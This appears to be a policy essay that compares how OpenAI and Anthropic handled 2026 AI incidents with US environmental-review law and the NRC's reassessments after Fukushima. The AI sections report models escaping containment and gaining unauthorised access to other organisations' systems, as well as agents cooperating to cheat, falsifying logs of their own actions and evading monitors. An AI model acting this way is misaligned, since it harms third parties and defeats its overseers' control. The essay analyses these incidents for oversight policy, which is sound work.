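The finding about GPT-6 Astra came from a planned evaluation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, but on 19 July a model from the same family, with different post-training, had broken into OpenAI's own research systems.

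OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It let each workload resume once it had moved that workload to a system that met the controls, giving priority to safety research. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still paused. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It did not publish how much evidence of good behaviour it had required.

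OpenAI needed better tests to settle Astra's rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September, 17 business days after the public warning, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The EU Code suggests 20 business days for a full evaluation, though some testing of Astra had taken place before the warning.

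OpenAI retested its safeguards too. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. In the test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's September post says Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra 0%, though it gives Sol's rate as 48% elsewhere. OpenAI decided the safeguards were strong enough for release, with the most advanced hacking functions initially limited to a small group of testers.

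OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the research model behind the July attack. This is hard to reconcile with its own account of the attack. One of the two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

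Hundreds of agents carried out the attack together, using login details that people had left exposed online. The rating could be defended on those grounds, because the threshold describes what a single model can do. But the agents ran on just two models, and an attacker could also run hundreds of copies. The rating mattered less for the research model once OpenAI had restricted access to it, but it still matters for Sol, which reproduced part of the attack and remained available to customers.

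### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls failed in one respect on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

This time OpenAI retested the containment by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research systems. Some reached the live internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, The Straits Times reported three weeks later in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

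The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that none of the escape routes it found was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This is narrower than claiming that no escape route exists. It would be a reasonable minimum standard for restarting, but OpenAI published it after the restart, so outsiders could not have used it to judge whether training should resume.

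By November, OpenAI had adopted the position that frontier models should train without live internet access. It had also built a control system that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra had passed OpenAI's tests of this behaviour weeks earlier, so a good result for one version did not carry over to the next. On 18 November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That condition is much vaguer than the one for Astra workloads in August, which could resume once they met specified security controls.

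### Anthropic's search and its pauses

Events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from US Representative Casar's office.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet because of a mistake in an outside partner's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest went unnoticed for about three months. The letter objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

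Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company stopped and what it required before restarting:

- It briefly paused internal cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them with a real-time monitor that blocks escape attempts and with stronger isolation for high-risk tests.
- It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models until partners accepted a set of practices. These include sealed test environments, explicit limits on what the model may target, live monitoring, and a check that each exercise has a solution.
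- It paused higher-risk RL environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which models train) for several weeks. Most resumed with a similar monitor, while some still needed manual review or an improved version of the monitor.

These conditions are clearer than most of OpenAI's, because readers can see which work was waiting for which safeguard. But they left a gap, because some partners used Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still developing matching practices for them on 31 August.

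According to the same post, Anthropic had already run a pause with defined exit conditions before the July incidents. In April, it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month after finding that some rewarded cheating and others contained errors. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and required every repaired one to pass a new review. It had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict conditions for their return.

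In September, Anthropic revised its first account of the incidents, reporting that its initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some in which the model had internet access. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass, and found no other case of similar severity.

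It also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models disregarded evidence to the contrary and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When investigators edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

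Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models may behave differently outside a simulation. Before July, it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release testing now includes one. Repeating the old evaluations would not have revealed the problem, since the incidents had happened during those evaluations.

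Anthropic's regular reporting was less responsive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Risk Report of 14 August covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic began the search that uncovered the incidents on 23 July, so its scaling policy did not require the report to analyse them.

### Which steps followed a written rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. The restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a company applying a rule it had already written. OpenAI imposed them when it could no longer rule out a Critical rating, 25 days before it confirmed the rating and earlier than the framework's wording strictly required.

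| Restriction | Rule in the company's earlier published policy | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the research model, July | None specific to such incidents | Case-by-case review |
| OpenAI pauses RL training for two weeks | None specific to such incidents | Stronger research security and monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, 7 August | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Each workload meets the new controls |
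| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | The 30-minute rule may have applied | Containment tests and repairs |
| Anthropic pauses external cyber evaluations | None specific to such incidents | Partners accept the new practices |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | None specific to such incidents | A new monitor or manual review |

OpenAI needed a rule for agents that reach the internet without permission, which its own controls already treated as a risk. Without one, it stopped the evaluations for good only after the agents had harmed another company. A company could defend improvisation on the grounds that nobody had foreseen hundreds of agents cooperating to cheat on a test, that a rule written in 2025 might have covered the wrong event, and that both companies stopped more work than their policies demanded. But OpenAI could have written a rule about unauthorized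 internet access without foreseeing the whole attack.

OpenAI is now writing rules for escalating incidents and pausing work. In its technical report, it promised to set severity-based triggers for escalation, covering attempts to get past security boundaries and unauthorised cooperation between agents, and to specify who can pause work and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

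### What outsiders could check

An outsider can reconstruct most of the dates from the published records but cannot judge whether the restrictions were sufficient. OpenAI excluded its own investigation and its planned fixes from METR's August inquiry. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. They considered the access valuable and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Even so, their findings mostly concern what the agents did during one week in July.

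In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its old transcripts, it found that the monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A reviewer who relies on transcripts alone could make the same mistake.

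METR wants future investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it more scope to do this. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

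In October, METR and Redwood published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

It is also unclear which of OpenAI's commitments a regulator could enforce. OpenAI explains how it meets its legal duties in the EU and California in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI failed to restrict a Critical model during development, it might therefore violate the Preparedness Framework without violating the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the one California can enforce.

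## Environmental review: the Elk Creek Dam and the duty to supplement

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which of the summer's findings warranted new tests, and no court reviewed their decisions. A US government agency that builds a dam or approves a highway has less freedom. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, people affected by a project can ask a judge to stop work if the agency has ignored important new evidence about the environment.

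An environmental impact statement is a detailed report on how a major government project would affect the environment and what the alternatives are. The agency must write it before deciding to go ahead, and must let the public and other agencies comment on a draft.

Large projects take years, and biologists and engineers keep learning about a site after the agency has finished its environmental impact statement. If they learn something important enough, the agency must write a supplement, which goes through much the same drafting and public comment as the original. The leading case on what counts as important enough is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989).

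### A dam, a memo and a set of soil maps

The Army Corps of Engineers planned three dams to control floods in Oregon's Rogue River Basin, including one on Elk Creek. The Rogue is one of the country's best fishing rivers, and fish have trouble seeing a lure in cloudy water. The Corps admitted in its 1971 impact statement for Elk Creek that it knew too little about how the dam would affect turbidity (cloudiness from suspended soil) and recommended more research.

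A computer study in 1974 predicted that the dam might at times add one to three units of turbidity to the river. Fly-fishing suffers at about 10 units and other kinds of fishing at about 20. The Corps drafted a supplement in 1975 but held it back to see what happened when Lost Creek Dam, another of the three, began operating. In 1979 it compared the study's predictions for Lost Creek with actual measurements there, and the results made it more confident in its forecast for Elk Creek. The Corps published the final supplement in December 1980. It expected no major harm to fish numbers, but warned that the two dams together might sometimes make fishing worse.

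The Corps decided in 1982 to build the dam, and Congress funded it in August 1985. Two months later, four Oregon groups, including fly-fishers and river guides, sued to stop construction. They relied partly on two documents that had appeared since the supplement.

One was an internal memo from February 1985 by two biologists at Oregon's Department of Fish and Wildlife, who drew on a draft study of Lost Creek Dam. They estimated that warming the river by 1°C in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60% to 80%. They also reported that 76% of the fall chinook in 1979 and 32% in 1980 had died before spawning, and suspected that Lost Creek Dam had contributed. The other document was a set of soil maps that the federal Soil Conservation Service drew in 1982. The groups argued that the soil near Elk Creek would make the water muddier than the Corps had forecast.

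The Corps replied in January 1986 with a "supplemental information report", a shorter document that its rules allowed when a full supplement was clearly unnecessary. It agreed that warmer water could harm young salmon but disputed the size of the effect. State scientists had since lowered their estimate of the loss to between 30% and 40%. The Corps calculated that the dam would noticeably warm the river only in July, August and December, and by no more than 0.6°C. Operators could also release water from any of five depths to partly control its temperature.

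The Corps pointed out that salmon had also died before spawning in the years before Lost Creek Dam closed off the river, and that no similar outbreak had followed the closing of the third dam. It hired two outside experts to review the draft study behind the memo. Both found faults, though one was more positive overall. The Corps did not discuss the soil maps and concluded only that turbidity would not differ from its 1980 forecast.

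### Three levels of court

The federal district judge ruled for the Corps in March 1986, finding that it had reasonably relied on the experts who discounted the new information. He also thought it illogical to require one new statement for the whole three-dam project when two of the dams were already built, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Marsh* (1986).

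The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in 1987. It considered the new information "probably accurate", though not conclusive, and thought the Corps' experts had not evaluated it carefully enough. In May 1989, with the dam about one-third built, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Corps' decision not to prepare a supplement.

The Court noted that the employees who wrote the memo had not promptly told the Corps about their concerns, and took this as a sign that the concerns were not very serious. That inference is weak, because employees who find a problem often write to their own managers first. These employees worked for a department that was officially neutral on the dam, and they had urged it to reconsider. If courts treated silence towards outsiders as a sign that a concern was minor, they would give less weight to a capability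 finding in an AI company's internal messages because staff had obeyed their confidentiality agreements.

Despite its victory, the Corps never finished the dam. It had not appealed the Ninth Circuit's separate ruling that it had failed to evaluate the combined effects of the whole project. In 2008 the Corps removed part of the structure so that fish could pass.

### From the purpose of the law to a test

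NEPA's text does not mention supplements. The U.S. Supreme Court derived the duty from the law's purpose, which is to stop an agency from acting on incomplete information "only to regret its decision after it is too late to correct". Allowing an agency to ignore environmental harm after initial approval would defeat that purpose. Regulations from the Corps and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, supported this reading by requiring a supplement when significant new information came to light.

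The Court then limited the duty. An agency does not have to write a supplement every time someone learns something new. Otherwise it could never finish, because each update would be out of date before the agency could act on it.

Between these extremes, the Court applied a "rule of reason", under which the duty depends on how valuable the new information is to a decision that is still pending. The agency must write a supplement if it still has major action to take and the information shows that this remaining action will affect the environment in a significant way, or to a significant extent, that the agency has not already considered.

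The agency has to take a "hard look" at the evidence to find out whether those conditions hold, even if it concludes that the evidence is unimportant. The Court found that the Corps had done so, because its staff and outside experts had examined the biologists' claims and the Corps had explained in writing why it disagreed.

A court reviewing the agency's conclusion asks only whether it was "arbitrary or capricious", meaning that the agency ignored relevant factors or made a clear error of judgement. The dispute over Elk Creek was mainly about facts, such as how much the water would warm, and the agency's scientists know more about salmon than judges do. An agency may therefore rely on its own qualified experts even if a judge finds the other side's experts more persuasive. But judges may not defer to an agency just because it wants to be finished, and must check that the record shows a reasoned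 decision about the new information.

The Court added that if everything in the two documents had been new and accurate, the Corps would have had to write another supplement. So this kind of information could require a supplement, and the Corps won because it had a reasonable rebuttal.

### The rule of reason as a proportionality test

The rule of reason compares the burden of more analysis with how much the results could still affect what the agency does, whereas the EU's proportionality principle, described earlier, compares a measure's burden with its aim. Statisticians can quantify the value of information to a decision, but the Court left that to judgement.

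Under this test, evidence that a dam will warm a river is very valuable while engineers can still change the design, but much less valuable once the concrete has set. Even an alarming finding about a well-studied danger may have little value if the agency assumed the same danger when it approved the project.

In the running example, new tests would be valuable because the developer could still respond to the outside team's result by restricting access, strengthening its safeguards or deciding not to build similar tools into its product. If it had already published the weights, tests could not help it control existing copies, but it could still use the test results to guide its next release and warn potential victims.

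Proportionality also affects how much analysis a hard look requires. *Acting with No Regret*, a 2014 review of 25 years of cases by Smith and Kanatas, makes this point and identifies a conflict within *Marsh*. Courts use "hard look" for the thorough analysis they expect in an original impact statement. If every claim of new information required the same effort, an agency would have to write most of a supplement just to decide whether it needed one.

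Smith and Kanatas conclude that the effort should match the importance of the information. They cite a case about a new taxiway at Boston's airport, in which opponents objected that aviation officials had measured emissions without modelling how the pollution would spread. The First Circuit, another appeals court, accepted the simpler method. At that stage, officials only had to find out whether the new data cast doubt on the original health analysis, not measure the health effects again. The light tests in the EU Code have a similar purpose.

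### What later courts found significant

*Marsh* did not define "significant". CEQ's regulations listed ten factors for judging the severity of an effect, including whether its risks were highly uncertain or unknown. But according to Smith and Kanatas, later courts seldom used these factors seriously. Most asked whether the new information presented a "seriously different picture" of the project's effects, a test that is not much clearer than "significant".

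The outcomes show more of a pattern. Courts tended to require more analysis when new information made severe harm more likely or larger, revealed an effect the agency had not examined, or undermined an important assumption. They tended not to when the agency had already considered something similar or when the claim was speculative. Agencies won most of the cases. Smith and Kanatas both worked as lawyers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which defends such decisions in court. Their advice leans towards deference, but they describe the agencies' losses as well as their wins.

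One of the losses was *Portland Audubon Society v. Babbitt* (1993), which concerned the northern spotted owl. The Bureau of Land Management had written impact statements for its logging plans between 1979 and 1983, and decided in 1987 not to supplement them. The Ninth Circuit held that scientific evidence available by 1987 raised serious doubts about whether the owl could survive if logging continued at the planned rate. This evidence undermined an assumption behind the plans.

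The Bureau had also argued that its next set of plans would deal with the evidence. Those plans had been due in 1990 and were still unfinished, and the court refused to let logging in owl habitat continue under the old ones. AI developers can make the same argument for leaving a finding to the next scheduled report or the next model's evaluation. The argument is reasonable if the next report is due in two weeks, but not if the model will be in use for months before then.

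In *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013), by contrast, opponents of new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia argued that the Fukushima accident of 2011 required a supplement. The court disagreed because the Commission had already analysed the environmental consequences of severe accidents at Vogtle, and the opponents had not identified any specific effect that it had missed. The court also faulted them for assuming that information important for reactor safety must be important for an environmental analysis.

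The owl studies bore directly on what the Bureau had assumed, whereas the Fukushima accident, though far bigger news, did not clearly contradict anything in the Vogtle statement. By the same reasoning, an incident at one AI company would oblige other developers to repeat their safety evaluations if they had assumed such an incident could not happen, for example because they thought their test environments were sealed.

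Courts have also had to decide whether a change that reduces harm requires a supplement. In the Eighth Circuit's *Arkansas Wildlife Federation v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2005), the Corps had replaced many miles of canals with pipelines in an irrigation project, which was better for wildlife habitat. The court upheld its decision not to write a supplement. It accepted that an improvement might require one, but thought this less likely than for a change that increased harm. This suggests that an AI developer that only tightens its safeguards should rarely have to repeat its safety tests.

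### Two telephone calls about zebra mussels

The clearest example of an inadequate look comes from the Fourth Circuit's *Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Glickman* (1996). Federal agencies planned to dam a West Virginia river that was home to 22 species of native mussel. After they finished the impact statement, the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the dam would bring in zebra mussels, an invasive species that kills native ones. A fisheries professor agreed that the effect downstream would be "devastating". He had consulted five other experts and gave the Corps their telephone numbers.

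Instead of calling them, a Corps biologist twice called the Corps' own water quality section, where staff predicted that zebra mussels would eventually infest all the area's waters anyway, perhaps carried in fishermen's bait buckets. The Corps then reprinted its earlier conclusion almost word for word. The Fourth Circuit ruled that the two calls did not satisfy the "hard look" requirement.

This court reviews such decisions in two steps, asking first whether the agency took a hard look and only then whether its conclusion was arbitrary. According to Smith and Kanatas, most federal appeals courts ask only about the conclusion, and agencies are much less likely to lose in those courts. The two-step approach seems better suited to capability findings, because a judge can tell whether the developer ran the new tools or merely asked a colleague for an opinion, even if the judge cannot tell whether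 the model is dangerous.

Smith and Kanatas think the Fourth Circuit may have been wrong, because more study could achieve little if zebra mussels were going to infest the river with or without the dam. Later events are evidence against this view.

The court sent the case back, and the agencies commissioned two expert studies and examined conditions at a similar lake. *Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Johnson* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1999) reports that they concluded the new lake would have too little calcium and too low a pH for zebra mussels to thrive. The Corps, which had earlier thought an infestation inevitable, now thought it unlikely. The agencies still decided to build the dam, but they had a much better reason and added a programme to monitor the water.

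The case also shows that an agency may not have to redo its whole review. The court had found a second fault, an inflated estimate of the dam's recreational benefits. The agencies re-examined only the mussels and the benefits, and the environmental groups complained that they should have reconsidered the entire project. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. Construction stopped while the agencies did the work, and almost two years passed between the first ruling and the new decision. Even a narrow re-evaluation can therefore cause a long pause if the agency first has to commission evidence it should have gathered earlier.

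Courts can also pause only part of a project. After finishing its impact statement for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a 253-mile shipping route, the Corps revised its plans and raised its forecast of first-year barge traffic from 8 million tons to 28 million. It did not write a supplement, and the only explanation in its files was a short internal memo with no data. In 1981 the Fifth Circuit ordered a supplement but halted only the parts of the project that had changed. It also let the district court exempt work from the halt if the public interest favoured continuing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supplemental EIS Mandated for Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway* (1981). OpenAI's gradual restart of Astra workloads was similar, except that OpenAI set the terms itself.

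However, the duty to take a hard look may not require an agency to search for new information. The Fourth Circuit did not fault the other agency behind the West Virginia dam for ignoring the mussels, because nobody had sent it the warnings. Smith and Kanatas infer that an agency need only consider what it comes across in its normal work or receives from others. The EU Code is stricter, since it requires developers to monitor their models after release.

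### When the duty ends

A supplement is useful only while the agency still has something to decide. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Off-road vehicle use on federal land in Utah had increased since the Bureau of Land Management approved its plans for the area, and conservation groups wanted the Bureau to consider whether it needed a supplement. The justices unanimously held that the federal action was the approval of a plan, which was already complete. The Bureau would need new analysis if it amended or revised a plan, but not just because conditions on the land had changed.

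At Elk Creek, by contrast, the Corps was still building the dam. The owl case might be harder to win after *Norton*, because the Bureau had approved its logging plans years before, although it still had to approve individual timber sales.

For an AI model, the limit depends on what counts as the action. If the action is the decision to release the model, it is complete on release day, and the duty would end just as outsiders begin to discover what the model can do. If the action is a continuing decision to run the model for customers, the duty lasts as long as the service does. The second view fits better when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no comparable decision left to make.

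### The federal law today

Congress's 2023 amendments to NEPA limit how long an agency may rely on a programmatic review without checking it again. These reviews cover a whole programme or region so that agencies can draw on them when they assess individual projects. An agency may rely on one for five years without re-evaluating it, unless there are substantial new circumstances or information about the significance of adverse effects. After five years, the agency must re-evaluate the analysis and its underlying assumptions before relying on them.

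Under the rule, new information can end the agency's reliance on the analysis at any time, and after five years the agency has to show that the analysis is still valid even if nobody has challenged it. Five years suits forests and rivers rather than AI models, but shifting the burden to the developer in the same way could also work after six months. The EU Code's six-monthly updates provide only part of this protection, because a developer may be able to skip one by asserting that its model has not changed.

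In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew CEQ's NEPA regulations, effective 11 April, including the rule on supplements that the Court had quoted in *Marsh*. Each agency now follows the statute, court decisions and its own procedures, so the details can differ between agencies.

The duty to supplement most likely survives, because the U.S. Supreme Court based it on the purpose of NEPA and used the regulations only as support. The Fifth Circuit had reached the same result in the Tennessee-Tombigbee case without applying CEQ's rule, which was not in force when the Corps revised its plans. But the duty is now more open to challenge. Smith and Kanatas note that the Supreme Court has several times struck down NEPA tests that lower courts invented without a basis in the statute's text, and the text still has no general rule on supplements.

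The Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. Opponents argued that the impact statement should have covered the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Court ruled that the agency did not have to analyse these separate projects and that judges must give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail to include. It added that a flaw in a statement does not necessarily invalidate the project's approval.

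*Seven County* was about an original statement, not a supplement, and the Court did not overrule *Marsh*. However, an agency that ignored new evidence could now argue that judges must respect its choice of how closely to examine that evidence. The ruling in the zebra mussel case would be harder to obtain today, though an agency that did almost nothing could still lose.

### California's presumption against reopening

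California has its own environmental review law, which applies to state and local agencies and calls the main document an environmental impact report. Under section 21166 of the state's Public Resources Code, once an agency has completed a report, nobody may require another unless the project or its circumstances change so substantially that the report needs major revisions, or new information becomes available that the agency did not know and could not have known when it completed the report.

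Section 15162 of the state's Guidelines, which are binding regulations despite their name, defines what new information counts. The information must be of substantial importance, and the agency must have been unable to discover it earlier "with the exercise of reasonable diligence". It must also show that the project will have a significant effect that the report did not discuss, that a known effect will be substantially more severe, or that a useful way to reduce the harm exists but the project's backers refuse to adopt it. Even then, information that appears after an agency approves a project does not reopen the approval. Instead, the next agency to make a discretionary decision about the project, if there is one, takes the information into account.

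The diligence requirement can exclude important facts. In *Citizens for Responsible Equitable Environmental Development v. City of San Diego* (2011), opponents of a development objected that its 1994 report had not considered greenhouse gases. A state appeals court refused to require a new report, because scientists had known about the greenhouse effect long before 1994.

The diligence requirement makes some sense in California, where opponents can challenge a weak report in court soon after the approval. It stops them from waiting ten years to raise something they could have raised at the start. It would work badly for AI evaluations, because outsiders usually can't see the full report, let alone sue over it. If a developer tested its model with poor tools when better ones were available, a higher score found later would not count as new, because the developer could have found it with reasonable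 diligence. The developer would then avoid re-evaluation because its first evaluation was careless. For AI models the requirement should be reversed, since missing a finding that it could easily have made is a reason to doubt the developer's other results too.

California's more useful idea is to have three documents of different sizes, set out in sections 15162 to 15164 of the Guidelines:

| Document | When the agency writes it | What it covers | Public comment |
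|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequent report | The conditions for reopening exist, and the old report needs major revisions | The project's effects, in a new full report | Yes |
| Supplement | The conditions exist, but minor additions would make the old report adequate | Only what the old report lacks | Yes |
| Addendum | The old report needs some changes, but none of the conditions exist | The changes, with a brief explanation of why a new report is unnecessary | No |

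An agency whose only option is a large document has a strong incentive to deny that a finding matters. The addendum lets it record a small change and explain its reasoning with little effort. An AI developer could use one to explain that a new tool had raised a model's hacking score by two points and that this did not change the safety conclusion. But a developer might also use an addendum for a 25-point gain, because it involves no outside comment. California reduces this risk by requiring substantial evidence for the decision not to write a larger document, which opponents can challenge in court.

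### The argument over deference

The main objection to *Marsh* is that it lets an agency dismiss bad news. The agency that wants to build the dam judges the evidence against it and chooses the experts who review that evidence, and courts defer to the agency when those experts disagree with others. The U.S. Supreme Court called the Corps' conclusion "perhaps disputable". It still accepted a report that the Corps wrote only after the lawsuit began, and it excused the Corps for not discussing the soil maps because older studies had covered turbidity. A supplement also only has to describe the harm, and NEPA permits the agency to go ahead even if the predicted harm is disastrous.

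Defenders of deference reply that decisions would otherwise never become final. The zebra mussel re-evaluation took nearly two years. If every project had to stop for that long, and a plausible new study appeared each year, no agency could finish a project with determined opponents. Delay can also harm the environment. The Arkansas irrigation project was partly meant to protect an aquifer that the region's farms depended on and that would otherwise run dry by 2015.

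This reply shows why some findings must not restart the work, which makes it a good argument for a materiality test but a weaker one for letting an interested party apply the test with little supervision. The hard look is a reasonable compromise because it takes much less work than a supplement and still forces the agency to engage with the evidence. This compromise depends on the agency putting its reasons in a record that opponents can read and a judge can review.

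AI developers in the US have no equivalent duty. Under a hard-look rule, OpenAI could have kept GPT-5.6 Sol's "High" rating for hacking after the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have had to explain in writing why the model did not need a higher rating.

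## Nuclear safety: reassessing hazards after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to question the safety analysis of every reactor already running in the country, although it did not oblige the agency to redo its environmental analysis of the new reactors at Vogtle. The running reactors had not changed, but the NRC spent most of the next decade finding out which of them faced stronger earthquakes or higher floods than their designers had assumed. Its commissioners split over whether operators had to prepare for these greater hazards.

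### What the accident revealed about other plants

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami more than 14 metres high into the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the earthquake and tsunami disabled most of the plant's electrical power. Operators needed that power to cool the fuel, and three reactors melted down.

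A plant's *design basis* includes the earthquake and flood that its safety equipment must withstand. Designers start from the most severe events on record for the area, then add a margin because the records are short and imprecise. Fukushima showed that a single event beyond the design basis can disable the main equipment and its backups together. A slightly more severe event can also do far more damage, which the NRC calls a "cliff-edge" effect. For example, a flood may do no damage until it rises above a doorway's threshold, then reach every pump in the room.

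An NRC task force concluded in July 2011 that US plants posed no imminent risk and could keep running. But the agency acknowledged in its *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2012) that it had never comprehensively updated the design basis of existing plants to reflect current knowledge. How well a plant was protected depended partly on when it was built and licensed.

Some of that knowledge predated the accident. While reviewing applications for new reactors, NRC staff had noticed that newer models predicted stronger earthquakes in the central and eastern US than the designers of existing plants had assumed. They opened a formal study in June 2005 and completed its risk assessment in September 2010. For some plants, the estimated chance that an earthquake would damage the reactor core had risen by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. The staff saw no immediate danger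 but thought the issue was serious enough to warrant considering regulatory action.

The NRC already had evidence about unchanged plants, but after more than five years it still did not know which equipment at each plant mattered most in an earthquake. The study had no deadline for a decision. Fukushima added little to what geologists knew about South Carolina or Missouri, two of the areas of concern, but it showed how much damage an underestimated hazard could do. In December 2011, Congress ordered the NRC to make operators re-evaluate earthquakes, floods and other external hazards "as expeditiously as possible".

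### The letters of March 2012

On 12 March 2012, the NRC wrote to the operators of all US power reactors under section 50.54(f) of its regulations. This section lets the agency demand written answers, under oath, to help decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Operators had to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards using the data and methods the NRC would expect for a new reactor. They also had to inspect their existing protections on foot. The agency expected these inspections to take about a year.

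The letter divided the work into two phases. In the first, operators would gather information through evaluations that, according to the letter, "do not revise the design basis of the plant". In the second, the NRC would decide whether any plant needed better protection. The agency aimed to finish the first phase within five years for most plants and within seven for all.

The NRC (2012) estimated that the whole request would take 13,300 hours per plant, or nearly 1.4 million hours across 104 reactors. For earthquakes, it allowed 1,700 hours to calculate the hazard and 3,500 to assess the resulting risk. An operator that could stop after the first calculation would therefore avoid about two-thirds of the expected earthquake analysis.

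On the day it sent the letters, the agency also ordered every plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power. Plants met the order largely with portable generators, pumps and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment. This was a suitable interim measure while the results were pending, because a spare pump is useful whatever has cut off the power. However, the equipment has to survive the event itself, and this requirement later became the centre of the dispute among the commissioners.

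### From hazard to risk, one step at a time

The earthquake procedure went from cheap calculations to expensive ones, and operators could leave it as soon as a result was reassuring enough:

1. The operator calculated how often the site should expect shaking of different strengths. From this it drew a curve, the ground motion response spectrum (GMRS), which gives the strength of shaking to plan for at each frequency of vibration. Frequency matters because a tall tank and a small electrical relay respond to different vibrations.
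2. It compared this curve with the plant's safe shutdown earthquake (SSE), the shaking in the original design basis. If SSE(f) ≥ GMRS(f) at every frequency f from 1 to 10 hertz, and the original design also covered the peak ground acceleration, the main analysis ended there. Some plants still had to check equipment that is sensitive to faster vibrations.
3. If the new curve was higher, the operator had to submit an interim evaluation with it, and describe any action it had taken or planned before the deeper analysis was complete.
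4. The NRC then decided whether the plant needed a deeper analysis, of what kind, and how soon. It considered how far the new hazard exceeded the old one, how high the hazard was in absolute terms, and what earlier studies had found about the plant's strength.

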